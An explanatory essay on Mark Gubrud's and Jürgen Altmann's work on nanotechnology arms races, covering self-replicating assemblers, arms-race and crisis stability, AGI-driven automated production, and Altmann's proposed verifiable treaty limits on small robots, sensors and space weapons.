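# Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann on nanotechnology arms races and preventive arms control

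## Molecular manufacturing and the stability of arms races

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote two of the earliest detailed studies of how nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic and molecular scale, might change relations between armed states. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which promotes advanced nanotechnology and debate about its consequences. He argued that automated production would make arms races between roughly equal powers unstable. Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, studied the military research that governments were already funding. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), he proposed limits on particular weapons and devices. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) is a shorter version of the same study.

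Gubrud and Altmann also wrote a paper together in 2002 on the risks of military nanotechnology, and both wanted states to agree on limits before the weapons existed. Gubrud based his argument on a technology that nobody had, while Altmann mostly drew on programmes that already had budgets and contractors. A reader who thinks Gubrud's technology is impossible can therefore still accept Altmann's case.

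### Two meanings of one word

Altmann defines nanotechnology as the study and engineering of structures between 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom, and 100 nanometres, the size of a large molecule. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is at least 50,000 nanometres wide. This definition is broad enough to include sunscreen and paint as well as experimental electronics. The first products were modest ones, such as coatings for computer disk heads, catalysts and particles in cosmetics.

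Governments funded this kind of nanotechnology. Smith (1998), in *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, put worldwide spending at more than $1 billion a year before the United States had a national programme. The US government started one in 2000, partly because officials thought the country was falling behind Europe and Japan. According to Altmann, by 2003 governments were spending $700–800 million a year in each of the United States, Western Europe and Japan, and the same amount in the rest of the world combined.

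The American engineer Eric Drexler used the word "nanotechnology" more narrowly. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981) he proposed that chemists learn to design proteins, use them to build molecular machinery, and use that machinery to position reactive groups of atoms precisely. His popular book *Engines of Creation* followed in 1986. In Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), a published exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, Drexler explained that he had introduced the word for this goal. After other researchers applied it to many other kinds of work, he renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing", meaning the making of products by machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Altmann calls it "molecular nanotechnology".

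Writers on defence often failed to distinguish current nanotechnology from molecular manufacturing. Peterson and Egan (2002), in *Small Security*, an overview for an American military readership, moved within a paragraph from current work on materials and electronics to tiny robots that would copy themselves. But a large budget for coatings and catalysts is not evidence that such robots will be built soon.

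### How an assembler would work

The central device in Drexler's proposal is the assembler, a hypothetical programmable molecular machine that could build many products, including copies of itself. It would take a small reactive molecule from a supply, carry it to a chosen spot on the object under construction, and hold it at the right angle until a bond formed. It would then let go and move to the next position in its program. Drexler called this mechanically guided chemistry mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and the chemist relies on differences in reactivity to get the right product. In one of Drexler's designs for depositing carbon, a tool pushes a carbon-bearing molecule into a strained bond on the workpiece, twists by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding the molecule to the tool, and pulls away to break the other.

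Living cells do something similar. Their ribosomes make proteins by reading a genetic code and joining amino acids from the surrounding fluid in the coded order. Drexler wanted a machine that would follow instructions in the same way but with a far wider choice of materials.

A single assembler would be too slow to be useful for making anything visible. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms. At a billion atoms a second, the upper figure that Smalley allowed for the sake of argument, one machine would take about 19 million years to place them. At a million a second, which is closer to Drexler's estimate, it would take about 19 billion years.

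Hence the copying. Suppose that an assembler consists of a billion atoms and places a million a second. It could build a duplicate in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, not far from the fifteen minutes that Gubrud gave as a possible replication time. Both machines then build duplicates, and so do all four. If every machine copies itself once in each period *T*, the number after time *t* is

*N* = 2^(*t*/*T*).

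Ten doublings turn one machine into about a thousand, twenty into a million, and sixty into 10¹⁸. With a doubling time *T* of fifteen minutes, sixty doublings take fifteen hours. If those machines then switched from copying themselves to making products, they could lay down more than twenty grams of carbon every second. The growth is exponential because each new machine can build more machines, whereas a car factory makes cars and stays the same size. It ends when raw material or energy runs short. Gubrud also expected early systems to be slower and to need special feedstocks and vats of fluid.

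Drexler later moved away from free-floating assemblers. By 2003 he was describing a desktop "nanofactory", in which computers, conveyors and positioning devices of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. Such a factory could still make more nanofactories, so the stock of equipment would still double. Gubrud's argument about arms races does not depend on which design is right.

### The dispute over feasibility

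Scientists disagreed about assemblers well before the public quarrel. In 1998 Smith reported that Smalley and the molecular modeller Ralph Merkle disagreed about when, or even whether, anyone would build one. Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of the carbon molecules called fullerenes, argued his case to a wide audience in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001).

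Smalley argued that how an atom bonds depends on the exact position of all the atoms near it, so a machine placing one atom must also control its neighbours, with an arm for each. The reaction takes place in a region about one nanometre across, and the arms would not fit because they are themselves made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would stick to the arm carrying it and often fail to come off in the right place. He concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world".

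George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, wrote a companion article in the same issue, *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001). He thought biology already outdid the imagined robots. According to a seminar report in the Foresight Institute's *Whitesides still skeptical of Drexler designs*, he asked how anyone would power an assembler, how it would get its instructions, and whether it would be strong enough to break the bonds between atoms. A good design could in principle resolve these engineering doubts, but Smalley made the stronger claim that no design could work.

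Drexler and his colleagues published rebuttals to both articles within weeks. Freitas and Merkle gave the fullest later reply in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so an experimenter can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very fine needle over a surface. If single atoms proved too awkward to handle, ordinary chemistry could supply larger parts of 10 to 100 atoms. Freitas and Merkle accepted that stickiness would make some reactions fail, but argued that this does not show that all would. Their best evidence was the ribosome, which builds precise molecules to order and has neither problem.

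The 2003 letters narrowed the disagreement. Drexler first accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, since Drexler had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. Smalley accepted that a machine with tools like enzymes or ribosomes could do precise chemistry, but he argued that it would be limited with or without water. Every enzyme we know of works in water, he said, and a machine that works in water cannot make silicon, steel or most of the other materials of modern industry. A machine that works without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody has. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would replace the liquid, bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart, reliably and about a million times a second. He based this on the calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules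 together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one you want, and that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work.

That last point seems to me​ the real crux, and the letters left it open.

The ribosome is proof that physics allows a programmable machine that builds molecules, but not that such a machine can work dry, with diamond or metal in place of protein. Freitas and Merkle were right that one working design would show an assembler is possible, while a proof of impossibility must rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of. This is reason to reject Smalley's "never", but it doesn't tell us how likely an assembler is or how soon one might arrive. The New Atlantis (2004) fairly judged that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology, but no one has built an assembler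 either.

Altmann took a cautious middle position. He knew of no refereed paper that criticised the basic concept of molecular manufacturing, and he thought that the 2003 letters had clarified little. Since assemblers did not obviously contradict the laws of nature, he wanted people to take them seriously as a possibility, though he admitted that any discussion would be speculative. American legislators, by contrast, changed the subject of a study in the 2003 nanotechnology bill from molecular manufacturing to "molecular self-assembly", a much less controversial process in which molecules arrange themselves. In the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, the industry spokesman Mark Modzelewski attributes the change to a lack of interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions" among scientists and in Congress.

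As of late 2026, nobody has built a molecular assembler or nanofactory. Freitas and Merkle had suggested that one might arrive between 2015 and 2019, based on a loose analogy with the 45 years between the first manual and the first automatic replicators at everyday scale. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a scanning probe microscope, trigger individual reactions, and place phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum devices. But they do this slowly, on tiny areas, with laboratory instruments far larger than the product, and none of these instruments makes copies of itself.

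### Stability, verification and timing

Drexler told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament". Gubrud borrowed Cold War strategists' terms for situations in which governments think this way.

Arms-race stability means that no side gains much by building weapons faster than its rival. It holds when the rival can match any increase and when a small lead makes little difference to the balance of power. The later decades of the Cold War came close, even though both sides had enormous arsenals. Gubrud estimated that the United States and the Soviet Union could have produced nuclear warheads several times faster without intolerable strain on their economies. They had no reason to, because each could already destroy the other and more warheads would not have changed that.

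Crisis stability is a condition in which no side gains much by striking first. Without it, each government may attack simply because it expects the other to. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the standard example of this danger. Long-range missiles had cut the warning of an attack to minutes, so bombers might be destroyed before they could take off, and both sides had plans to strike first if a general war seemed to be starting. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles later eased the problem because an attacker could not find them all, and so could not escape retaliation by striking first.

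States that want to keep such a balance by agreement need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can visit bases and factories. No method catches everything, but a treaty can survive small violations as long as the other parties would discover serious cheating in time to respond. The danger is breakout, a rapid build-up by a state that leaves or breaks the agreement. The faster a state can produce weapons, the less time the others have to notice.

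Timing matters just as much. Altmann lists the hydrogen bomb, the long-range ballistic missile and the missile with several warheads as technologies that made the Cold War more dangerous and that governments then found very hard to reduce. For example, a missile with several warheads can threaten several enemy silos at once, which gives an advantage to whoever fires first. The United States began to deploy such missiles in 1970. Two years later the superpowers froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the warheads inside the missiles. The Soviet Union soon deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles. In 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed a treaty to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but it never came into force.

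A government that agrees to arms control before deployment gives up only an option, but afterwards it must scrap weapons it has paid for and built its plans around, and trust that its rival has not hidden a few. Gubrud thought intrusive monitoring would be much easier to accept in peacetime than during a confrontation. He also saw that arms control has no natural source of political support except public anxiety about war, which is lowest in the quiet years when governments could achieve most.

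## Gubrud's 1997 argument that automated production would make arms races unstable

Gubrud began his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* by attacking American military planners' assumption that the United States would keep its military advantage. The country was then spending nearly as much on its armed forces as the rest of the world combined. The planners drew their confidence from the Gulf War of 1991, when American forces used precision weapons, stealth aircraft and night vision to beat Iraq quickly and with few losses. But Iraq's technology was a generation old, and it had few resources of its own and no allies, so the victory was a poor guide to a war with an equal. Gubrud asked what would happen between equals once both could automate production.

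### Why states would race even without a lasting lead

Gubrud expected that no state would monopolize molecular manufacturing. In 1997 nobody was close enough to building assemblers to race for them, but he thought a race would start once success looked about five years away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in front and countries such as Russia, China, India and Israel behind them. Being first would be very expensive and costs would then fall steeply, so even a huge national project would gain a lead of only a few years. He doubted that any government would fund one, because there was no obvious threat like the one that prompted the atomic bomb project. Sceptics would prevail, the research would have to pay for itself commercially, and the industry would develop in several countries at once.

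But a few years is a long time for machines that double in number in minutes, and Gubrud accepted that a state with a big enough lead could at some point disarm every rival, perhaps with few casualties. He thought this unlikely, mostly for political reasons. Nuclear weapons would keep deterring attack until the new technology was very refined, and the leaders of a democracy would probably avoid starting an unprovoked war, even against a large country that had given up its nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the other states would be catching up. This is the weakest step in his argument because it depends on the restraint of whichever government is ahead.

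Rivals could not count on that restraint either, and Gubrud thought their fear was the strongest reason to expect a race. A government would arm because another might gain a decisive lead, however improbable that was. Automated production would also remove cost as the usual limit on arms. Most countries have enough raw material for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. A country that could multiply its forces cheaply and chose not to would be keeping them orders of magnitude smaller than they could be, and Gubrud did not expect that to last. He imagined cautious first increases, which others would notice and match. People would foresee the danger, but they had also foreseen the danger of nuclear weapons, and in the 1950s the United States still kept its forces ready for a massive first strike even after the Soviet Union could clearly retaliate.

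He also expected the technology to give states more to fight over. Countries that made everything at home from local materials would trade less and so have less reason to keep the peace. People who lost their jobs might turn to demagogues. The oceans, Antarctica and space would become worth exploiting before states had agreed who owned what, and Gubrud thought this dispute could set even friendly democracies against each other.

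### Self-copying factories and the late starter

Gubrud described a build-up in which the first machines would copy themselves until they ran short of material or energy, which might take only hours. They would then make more specialised production machines, which would make the weapons. The whole process could take as little as a day if any special facilities were already in place. A state that started late would fall behind by roughly a factor of two for each generation of copying it missed.

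The arithmetic is simple. If both sides double their stock in a period *T*, and one starts later by a delay *d*, then as long as both are still growing the leader is ahead by a factor of

*R* = 2^(*d*/*T*).

This example takes its fifteen-minute replication time from Gubrud, and the rest is illustrative. Two states have the same technology and resources, and each owns one kilogram of replicators. The second state starts one hour late, which puts it four doublings behind, a ratio of 16 to 1. After ten hours, the leader's kilogram has doubled forty times to about a trillion kilograms, while the rival has about 69 billion. If raw materials limit each state to a trillion kilograms, the leader now stops growing while the rival keeps doubling. The ratio falls to 8 to 1 after fifteen minutes and 4 to 1 after thirty, and the two are level at the end of the eleventh hour.

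So the late starter reaches the same amount as the leader one hour later. The lead is more dangerous because it is temporary, since the government that holds it knows it must act before the lead disappears. Gubrud thought even an advantage of a few to one might make a first strike look certain to succeed.

Real rivals would not be exactly matched, and both could foresee all this. A state with poorer technology or less territory would have a reason to start early and in secret, then attack once its enemy found out. An established power that saw a weaker rival building very fast would have a reason to attack before being overtaken. An unstable arms race therefore leads to an unstable crisis, in which each side has a reason to attack first.

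The danger of a delay depends on its length relative to the time production takes to double. If production doubles once a year, a country that starts a month late is about 6% behind, and it would have to wait four years to fall 16 to 1 behind. A government that takes three months to notice a build-up, debate it and respond is therefore in little danger from a rival that doubles production yearly, but by then it has already lost the race to one that doubles every fifteen minutes.

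The illustration exaggerates the leader's advantage in one respect. It counts only replicators, but states would enter the race with their existing arsenals. An hour after the start, the leader has sixteen kilograms of machinery to the rival's one, but sixteen kilograms is too little to be a threat. The ratio matters only once the new weapons outweigh the old ones, and by then the rival has less time left before it catches up.

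### Forces mixed together at sea and in orbit

Gubrud thought the race would continue even after materials ran out. Each side would keep improving and rearranging its forces, and would look for more matter in places nobody owned, mainly the oceans and space. The rival forces would mingle there, and he considered this the clearest case for striking first.

Gubrud argued that missile submarines would lose the safety they had in the Cold War. Cheap miniature sensors, spread through the sea in enormous numbers, would find anything as large as an American Trident submarine. Small fighting machines would fill the water too, so each side's machines would always be close to the other's. One side could send its machines a coded order shortly before an attack, and they would all strike at the same moment, everywhere. The victim might have programmed its machines to hit back, but a warning cannot travel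 faster than light, and relaying it takes extra time. By the time one machine had warned another, the second would be under attack as well.

Each side may add weapons to feel safer, but this further shortens everyone's warning time. If weapons are spread evenly through a fixed volume, the average distance between neighbours is inversely proportional to the cube root of their number. Eight times as many weapons halve that distance, and so halve the time a weapon of a given speed needs to cross it.

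Gubrud thought orbit would be the most dangerous place because weapons there could strike at or near the speed of light, too fast for any warning to arrive first. Distances along land borders would not shrink towards zero in the same way, but fast missiles could still do enormous damage in the first minutes. He also considered attackers burrowing through bedrock, but thought defenders could probably detect and stop them. He expected that settlements in deep space would one day be out of reach of a first strike, but that disputes over territory in space would begin long before then.

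Gubrud gave little attention to what happens after a surprise attack. Factories that can arm a country in a day could replace its losses just as quickly, so destroying a fleet would not decide a war unless the attacker could also reach the factories. Surprise would still give an advantage at sea or in orbit, but a smaller one than against a navy that takes ten years to replace.

### How nuclear deterrence might weaken

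Gubrud described three ways in which a technologically advanced enemy might take away a state's ability to destroy its attacker after any first strike. That ability should otherwise protect the state from this instability.

The first was shelter. Nothing survives inside a nuclear fireball, but replicating machines could dig deep tunnels for an entire population, with sealed air supplies, shock absorbers, and transport to empty the cities in perhaps a few hours. The tunnels might take days to build. A nuclear power that started digging would alarm its rivals, so it might wait for a crisis. A country without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, might feel free to dig at any time, and the nuclear powers would then find it hard not to do the same.

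Gubrud also thought that small, capable interceptors in almost unlimited numbers could thin out a limited attack, and that shelters would reduce the harm from the warheads that got through. He granted that missile defence has always been at a disadvantage, because even one warhead that gets through does unacceptable damage, and an attacker can set warheads to explode when intercepted, destroying part of the defence.

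The third was sabotage by devices as small as tiny insects, which could enter a country unnoticed and wait beside its missiles until ordered to disable them. Gubrud thought finding them might be the country's last warning of an attack. But because governments have traditionally tolerated peacetime spying, the country would not know whether the devices were there to spy or to start a war.

Gubrud admitted that all of these scenarios assume the other side does not respond. A nuclear state that was falling behind could hide its weapons better, design new ones to get past defences, or build more. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and stockpiles had peaked at close to 50,000 in the mid-1980s. He estimated that, with conventional technology alone, China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in a decade or so, and the United States hundreds of thousands.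 With nanotechnology, arsenals could reach millions. Since radiation is likely to damage tiny machines, states might also build weapons designed to make whole regions radioactive. The result would be a new balance of terror, far worse than the old one and perhaps still unstable.

Recent writers on AI have examined the same weakness in deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction, which depends on each side's weapons surviving a first strike. Luisa Rodriguez similarly asked the national security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani whether AI could locate and destroy all of an adversary's nuclear weapons. This bears on Gubrud's claims about sensors and sabotage, since better software might help find hidden weapons without new manufacturing methods. His shelters and massed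 interceptors, however, require the explosive growth in production, which a lead in software alone would not supply.

### Artificial general intelligence without assemblers

Gubrud argued that advanced AI could lead to essentially the same dilemmas even if assemblers proved unworkable, because the scale of industry and war depends on people more than on materials or technology. People take about twenty years to raise and educate, and they get tired, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to fight. If machines could replace human brains throughout the economy, a government could order a military build-up that began at once and met no resistance from its own workers and soldiers.

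In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military task. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious. His examples of such tasks were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle.

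Gubrud's paper contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence", but the people who made it popular did not get it from him. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and wanted a less controversial title than "Real AI". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

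Gubrud linked AGI back to arms races by remarking that a fully automated production system is by definition potentially self-replicating. If machines do all the work of making machines, including mining and construction, factories can build factories without waiting for more workers. He expected this replication to be much slower with ordinary industrial methods than with assemblers. He thought the worst case would be for assemblers to arrive with or after AGI, when machines could design and deploy weapons too quickly for anyone to control. If assemblers came first, people might have time to get used to the idea of self-copying factories.

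### Automation in 2026

By late 2026 AI was taking over intellectual work much faster than factory work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new tests of public models by the evaluation group METR. METR rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of these tasks doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and METR found in its update that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

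Factories have changed far more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate the number doubles about every eight years. China accounted for 59% of new installations. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and the robots could do little useful work, so most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

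Better AI would not remove every obstacle at once. Denain and Rivière found that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The world's supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, would cap output at roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. These limits can rise, but they count against Gubrud's view that people alone set the scale of production. A plan to make ten million humanoids a year would also still require between 40,000 and 120,000 workers to operate the plants.

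Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the US government's record of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if robots and computers replaced its workers. At that rate, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, since new factories are useless without people to staff them, whereas an automated economy could reinvest nearly all of its output. Binder expects growth to be slower at first, with overall production taking several years to double, because the world has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make more of them quickly.

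Some researchers think that growth could eventually be much faster. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for weekly doubling times, and expect the last phase of the process to be atomically precise manufacturing, which would bring back Gubrud's original technology. Putting these rates into the formula above gives very different races:

| Doubling time | What doubles | Leader's advantage if the rival starts a month late | Delay that puts the rival 16 to 1 behind |
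|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Gubrud's replicators | Leader reached its resource limit weeks ago | 1 hour |
| 1 week | Highly advanced automated industry | About 20 to 1 | 4 weeks |
| 1 year | Automated economy using 2017 methods | About 6% | 4 years |
| 8 years | Industrial robots at the 2025 growth rate | Less than 1% | 32 years |

Arms production has grown faster than a yearly doubling before. Denain and Rivière report that American fighter aircraft production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Governments could see such a build-up and respond to it. A lead would still matter, since Binder points out that with yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production. But a lead that large would come from years of delay, so governments would not have to decide within an hour how to respond.

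The AI half of Gubrud's argument therefore holds in a weaker form. AGI without assemblers could produce a fast and dangerous arms race, but at yearly doubling times it would not create the pressure to start first that he found in replicators. His worry about competition in the quality of weapons is more pressing, because AI can already do much of the software and research work that new weapons depend on. However, METR's four-month doubling time measures the difficulty of tasks, so it would be a mistake to use it in the formula as the growth rate of an arsenal.

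### What Gubrud wanted states to do

Gubrud conceded that a ban on using assemblers to make weapons is easy to dismiss as unverifiable. He therefore focused on limiting the quantity of weapons, which he considered the most threatening part of the build-up. States could promise not to produce weapons in huge numbers and not to prepare the facilities for doing so. Other states could verify this promise if each state let its treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on its territory. Gubrud knew that such an arrangement would be open to breakout and fragile in a crisis, when even a threat of force might lead governments to withdraw.

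His most specific proposal was a global treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against aiming ground-based weapons at objects in space. This follows from his argument, since warning times would be shortest in orbit. A recent American test of a ground-based laser against satellites had appalled him. He also wanted states to settle the law of the sea and of outer space, and to divide the resources there, before anyone could exploit them, since governments can compromise more easily over a seabed that is not yet worth anything.

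Gubrud thought that, in the long run, only an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime", could avoid war between states armed with nanotechnology. He did not want a world government that could turn into a tyranny. Nations would agree on common laws and norms but keep their own laws and customs at home. They would have to give up the right to defend themselves independently, and he knew this was far from anything governments were considering.

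Gubrud also called for complete nuclear disarmament, which fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument. His case for instability applies to a confrontation without a balance of terror, and he wrote that large numbers of nuclear weapons ought to deter any adventure likely to lead to their use. He acknowledged the conflict, but argued that the nuclear powers had no quarrel serious enough to justify exposing everyone to annihilation and that nations had to learn to trust one another enough to live without massive arsenals. He also did not trust deterrence to last, because he doubted that commanders would stay calm with enemy forces all around their own.

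This is a good argument for disarmament in the world of 1997, but it is weaker for the world Gubrud predicted, and the order of his programme weakens it further. He wanted governments to begin nuclear disarmament immediately, while the integrated security system would come "ultimately". If they disarmed but failed to build that system, rival states could acquire replicators with neither nuclear deterrence nor a common authority to restrain them. Gubrud could have avoided this by making the last stages of disarmament conditional on a working security system, but he did not.

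## Altmann's method and the limits he proposed in 2006

Altmann built his work around what inspectors would look for, a question Gubrud wrote little about. He had studied the technical side of disarmament since 1985, and in 1988 he founded a project at the University of Bochum on using automatic sensors to monitor treaties. The project tested whether the sensors could detect the sound, vibration and magnetic signals of tanks, trucks and military aircraft.

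Altmann gives his full case in *Military Nanotechnology*. He dated the preface April 2004, two years before the book came out, so its forecasts start from that date. The shorter 2005 report for the German Foundation for Peace Research, which had paid for the project, contains the same criteria, proposed limits and survey of military spending. Only the book assesses molecular manufacturing and explains at length how to design a limit.

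Gubrud commented on parts of the book. In their 2002 paper, published in a European Communities volume on the societal implications of nanotechnology, he and Altmann called for governments to assess military uses and control them preventively. In *Anticipating military nanotechnology* (2004), Altmann and Gubrud began with some military visionaries' description of a soldier who would fire small self-guided missiles from a rifle and send out flying mini-robots as scouts. They pointed out that nanotechnology would not make this soldier immune to ordinary explosives, heavy-calibre fire or nuclear weapons. They argued that all sides would be safer if states reliably and verifiably contained the more dangerous applications.

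### What the military was paying for

According to Altmann's report, the US Defense Department was the largest spender in the American nanotechnology programme in 2003, with $243 million of the $770 million national budget, slightly more than the National Science Foundation. A little under half of the military money went to basic research, and the rest to applied research and early technology development. The $243 million excludes the later stages, in which the armed forces turn research into specific products.

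He also went through the 423-page budget of DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research. He classed 36 of its 313 programmes as nanotechnology in a narrow sense, with $468 million of funding in 2003. One of them aimed to build an atomic clock smaller than a cubic centimetre. Another 51 programmes, with $547 million, were more loosely connected, because they dealt with subjects such as robotics and artificial intelligence that might use nanotechnology later. In one of these, researchers used electrodes in a rat's brain to steer it.

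These sums are far above the $101 million that the national programme listed for DARPA. Altmann suggested this was because many of the programmes included other work whose cost he could not separate, and because DARPA probably did not report all its nanotechnology under the national heading. He called his sorting "superficial and somewhat arbitrary" and said it overestimated the expense. The $243 million is therefore the safer figure for spending, while the DARPA count is better evidence of how many different things the military hoped to get from the technology.

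His comparison with other countries is much rougher. He knew that Britain had spent about €2.1 million in 2001, increased this by half for 2003, and assumed that France and the Netherlands spent about the same. He found no reliable information on Russia or China, so he guessed that they devoted the same share of their military research to nanotechnology as Britain and France, about 0.1 per cent, which gave $2 million for Russia and $1 million for China. Adding an allowance for ten to twenty other countries, he estimated the total outside the United States at $30–40 million. American spending would then be six to eight times as high, and he widened the range to four to ten times to be cautious.

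Most of this estimate is guesswork, but the United States would have led even if it were far off. Other countries would have needed to spend about $120 million, at least three times what Altmann estimated, to reduce the American lead in spending to two to one. Altmann thought the United States was probably in "a virtual arms race with itself" and could hold back for a considerable time without facing new technological threats. He wanted to use that time to negotiate treaties. He also warned that the other countries' budgets were small enough to grow quickly.

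From these programmes and his own analysis, Altmann drew up a list of possible military uses, most of them ten or more years away. A reviewer in Forum on Physics & Society, a newsletter of the American Physical Society, observed that he considered any technology that was physically possible. The list includes a hypothetical miniature fusion bomb set off by antimatter, but most of it was less fanciful. When Altmann began, around 2000, he had to think up many of the uses himself, and by the time he finished the book, the United States had announced research programmes for nearly all of them.

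### From a list of uses to a list of dangers

Altmann's case for limits starts from the security dilemma. A state that arms to defend itself usually also gains some ability to attack, so its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn. Better technology makes this worse when it shortens warning times or puts more targets within reach. He argues that even allies feel the pressure, since alliances can end and partners want equipment that works together. An agreed limit can break the cycle if the parties can verify it. He expected limits between states to help against terrorists too, because terrorists were unlikely to develop such weapons themselves and more likely to get them from a country that had.

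Altmann describes preventive arms control in four steps. Researchers analyse the technology, examine how armed forces might use it, assess both against a set of criteria, and then devise possible limits and ways of verifying them. Ideally, governments would then start negotiating.

The ten criteria come from Neuneck and Mölling, who published them in 2001 as part of a group of German projects on preventive arms control. They fall into three groups, under which a new military technology should not:

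- endanger existing or intended arms control treaties, violate humanitarian law, or be useful for weapons of mass destruction;
- destabilise the military situation, cause a technological arms race, or lead to the spread of military technology and knowledge;
- endanger people, the environment and sustainable development, social and political systems, or infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies.

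In the book, Altmann marks each use as a danger, neutral or an improvement under every criterion. Almost everything counts as a danger under arms racing and proliferation, since other armies will want anything that helps one army. Camouflage that changes colour, for example, is marked as a danger under only those two criteria, and he proposes no limit on it. In practice, his proposed limits therefore depend on the other eight criteria. He noticed this and considered reserving the arms-race criterion for exceptionally strong cases. He also admitted that three grades are coarse, but wondered whether a finer scale would only seem more exact.

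Altmann did not propose a limit on everything he rated badly. For example, computer modelling might let a state design new nuclear warheads without testing them, but nobody could verify a limit on modelling when computers were spreading everywhere. He hoped that military leaders would still insist on testing a new warhead before deploying it, in which case the existing ban on nuclear tests would be enough.

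### Limits that an inspector can see

To control military nanotechnology, Altmann proposed limits on whole systems that an inspector can recognise from outside, whatever technology they contain. He chose these over limits on components, which he argues in the book would fail. His example is an imaginary ban on microprocessors above a certain speed in military equipment. Inspectors would have to open up every military system to check compliance, and no state would accept that.

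Most of his limits would apply from the development stage on. They also build on existing agreements, including the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which caps tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons.

| Area | Proposed limit | Exceptions | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sensors | Ban on self-contained sensor systems smaller than 3–5 cm, military and civilian | Possibly some important civilian uses; sensors built into larger equipment are not covered | On-site inspections with magnifying equipment |
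| New conventional weapons | Ban on metal-free small arms, light weapons and ammunition; ban on missiles smaller than 0.2–0.5 m; update the CFE Treaty and copy it in other regions | Non-metallic weapons needed urgently, if makers build in metal patterns; fireworks and rockets that carry lifelines to ships | On-site inspections with auxiliary equipment |
| Implants and other changes to the body | Ten-year moratorium, military and civilian, with the option to extend it | Anything with a direct medical purpose | If necessary, access to clinics and surgical records, and interviews |
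| Vehicles without crews, above 0.2–0.5 m | Ban on reusable armed military vehicles; numerical limits on unarmed ones | Cruise missiles and other single-use weapons | On-site inspections, exchanges of data, and states' own means such as satellites |
| Small robots, below 0.2–0.5 m | General ban, military and civilian | Space exploration, dangerous or collapsed buildings, narrow pipes, surgery; for the military, surgery only | On-site inspections with magnifying equipment |
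| Small satellites and launchers | Ban on all space weapons; regulation of small satellites and launchers | Satellites that are not weapons, including military ones | Observation from the ground; inspection before launch |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Keep the existing conventions and clarify that they cover artificial agents; add a biosecurity convention | No new ones | Existing chemical inspections; a new protocol for biological weapons |

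Some of these proposals were old. Many governments had wanted a ban on space weapons for decades, and Altmann acknowledged that several of his recommendations were not specific to nanotechnology. He also wanted to close a loophole in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes". A machine smaller than a cell might instead do its damage mechanically or with heat, so he suggested that the parties agree to count any such damage as chemical.

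Altmann proposed the moratorium on implants because he thought that society needed time to decide how far healthy people should alter their bodies, and that armies might settle the question first by altering soldiers' bodies.

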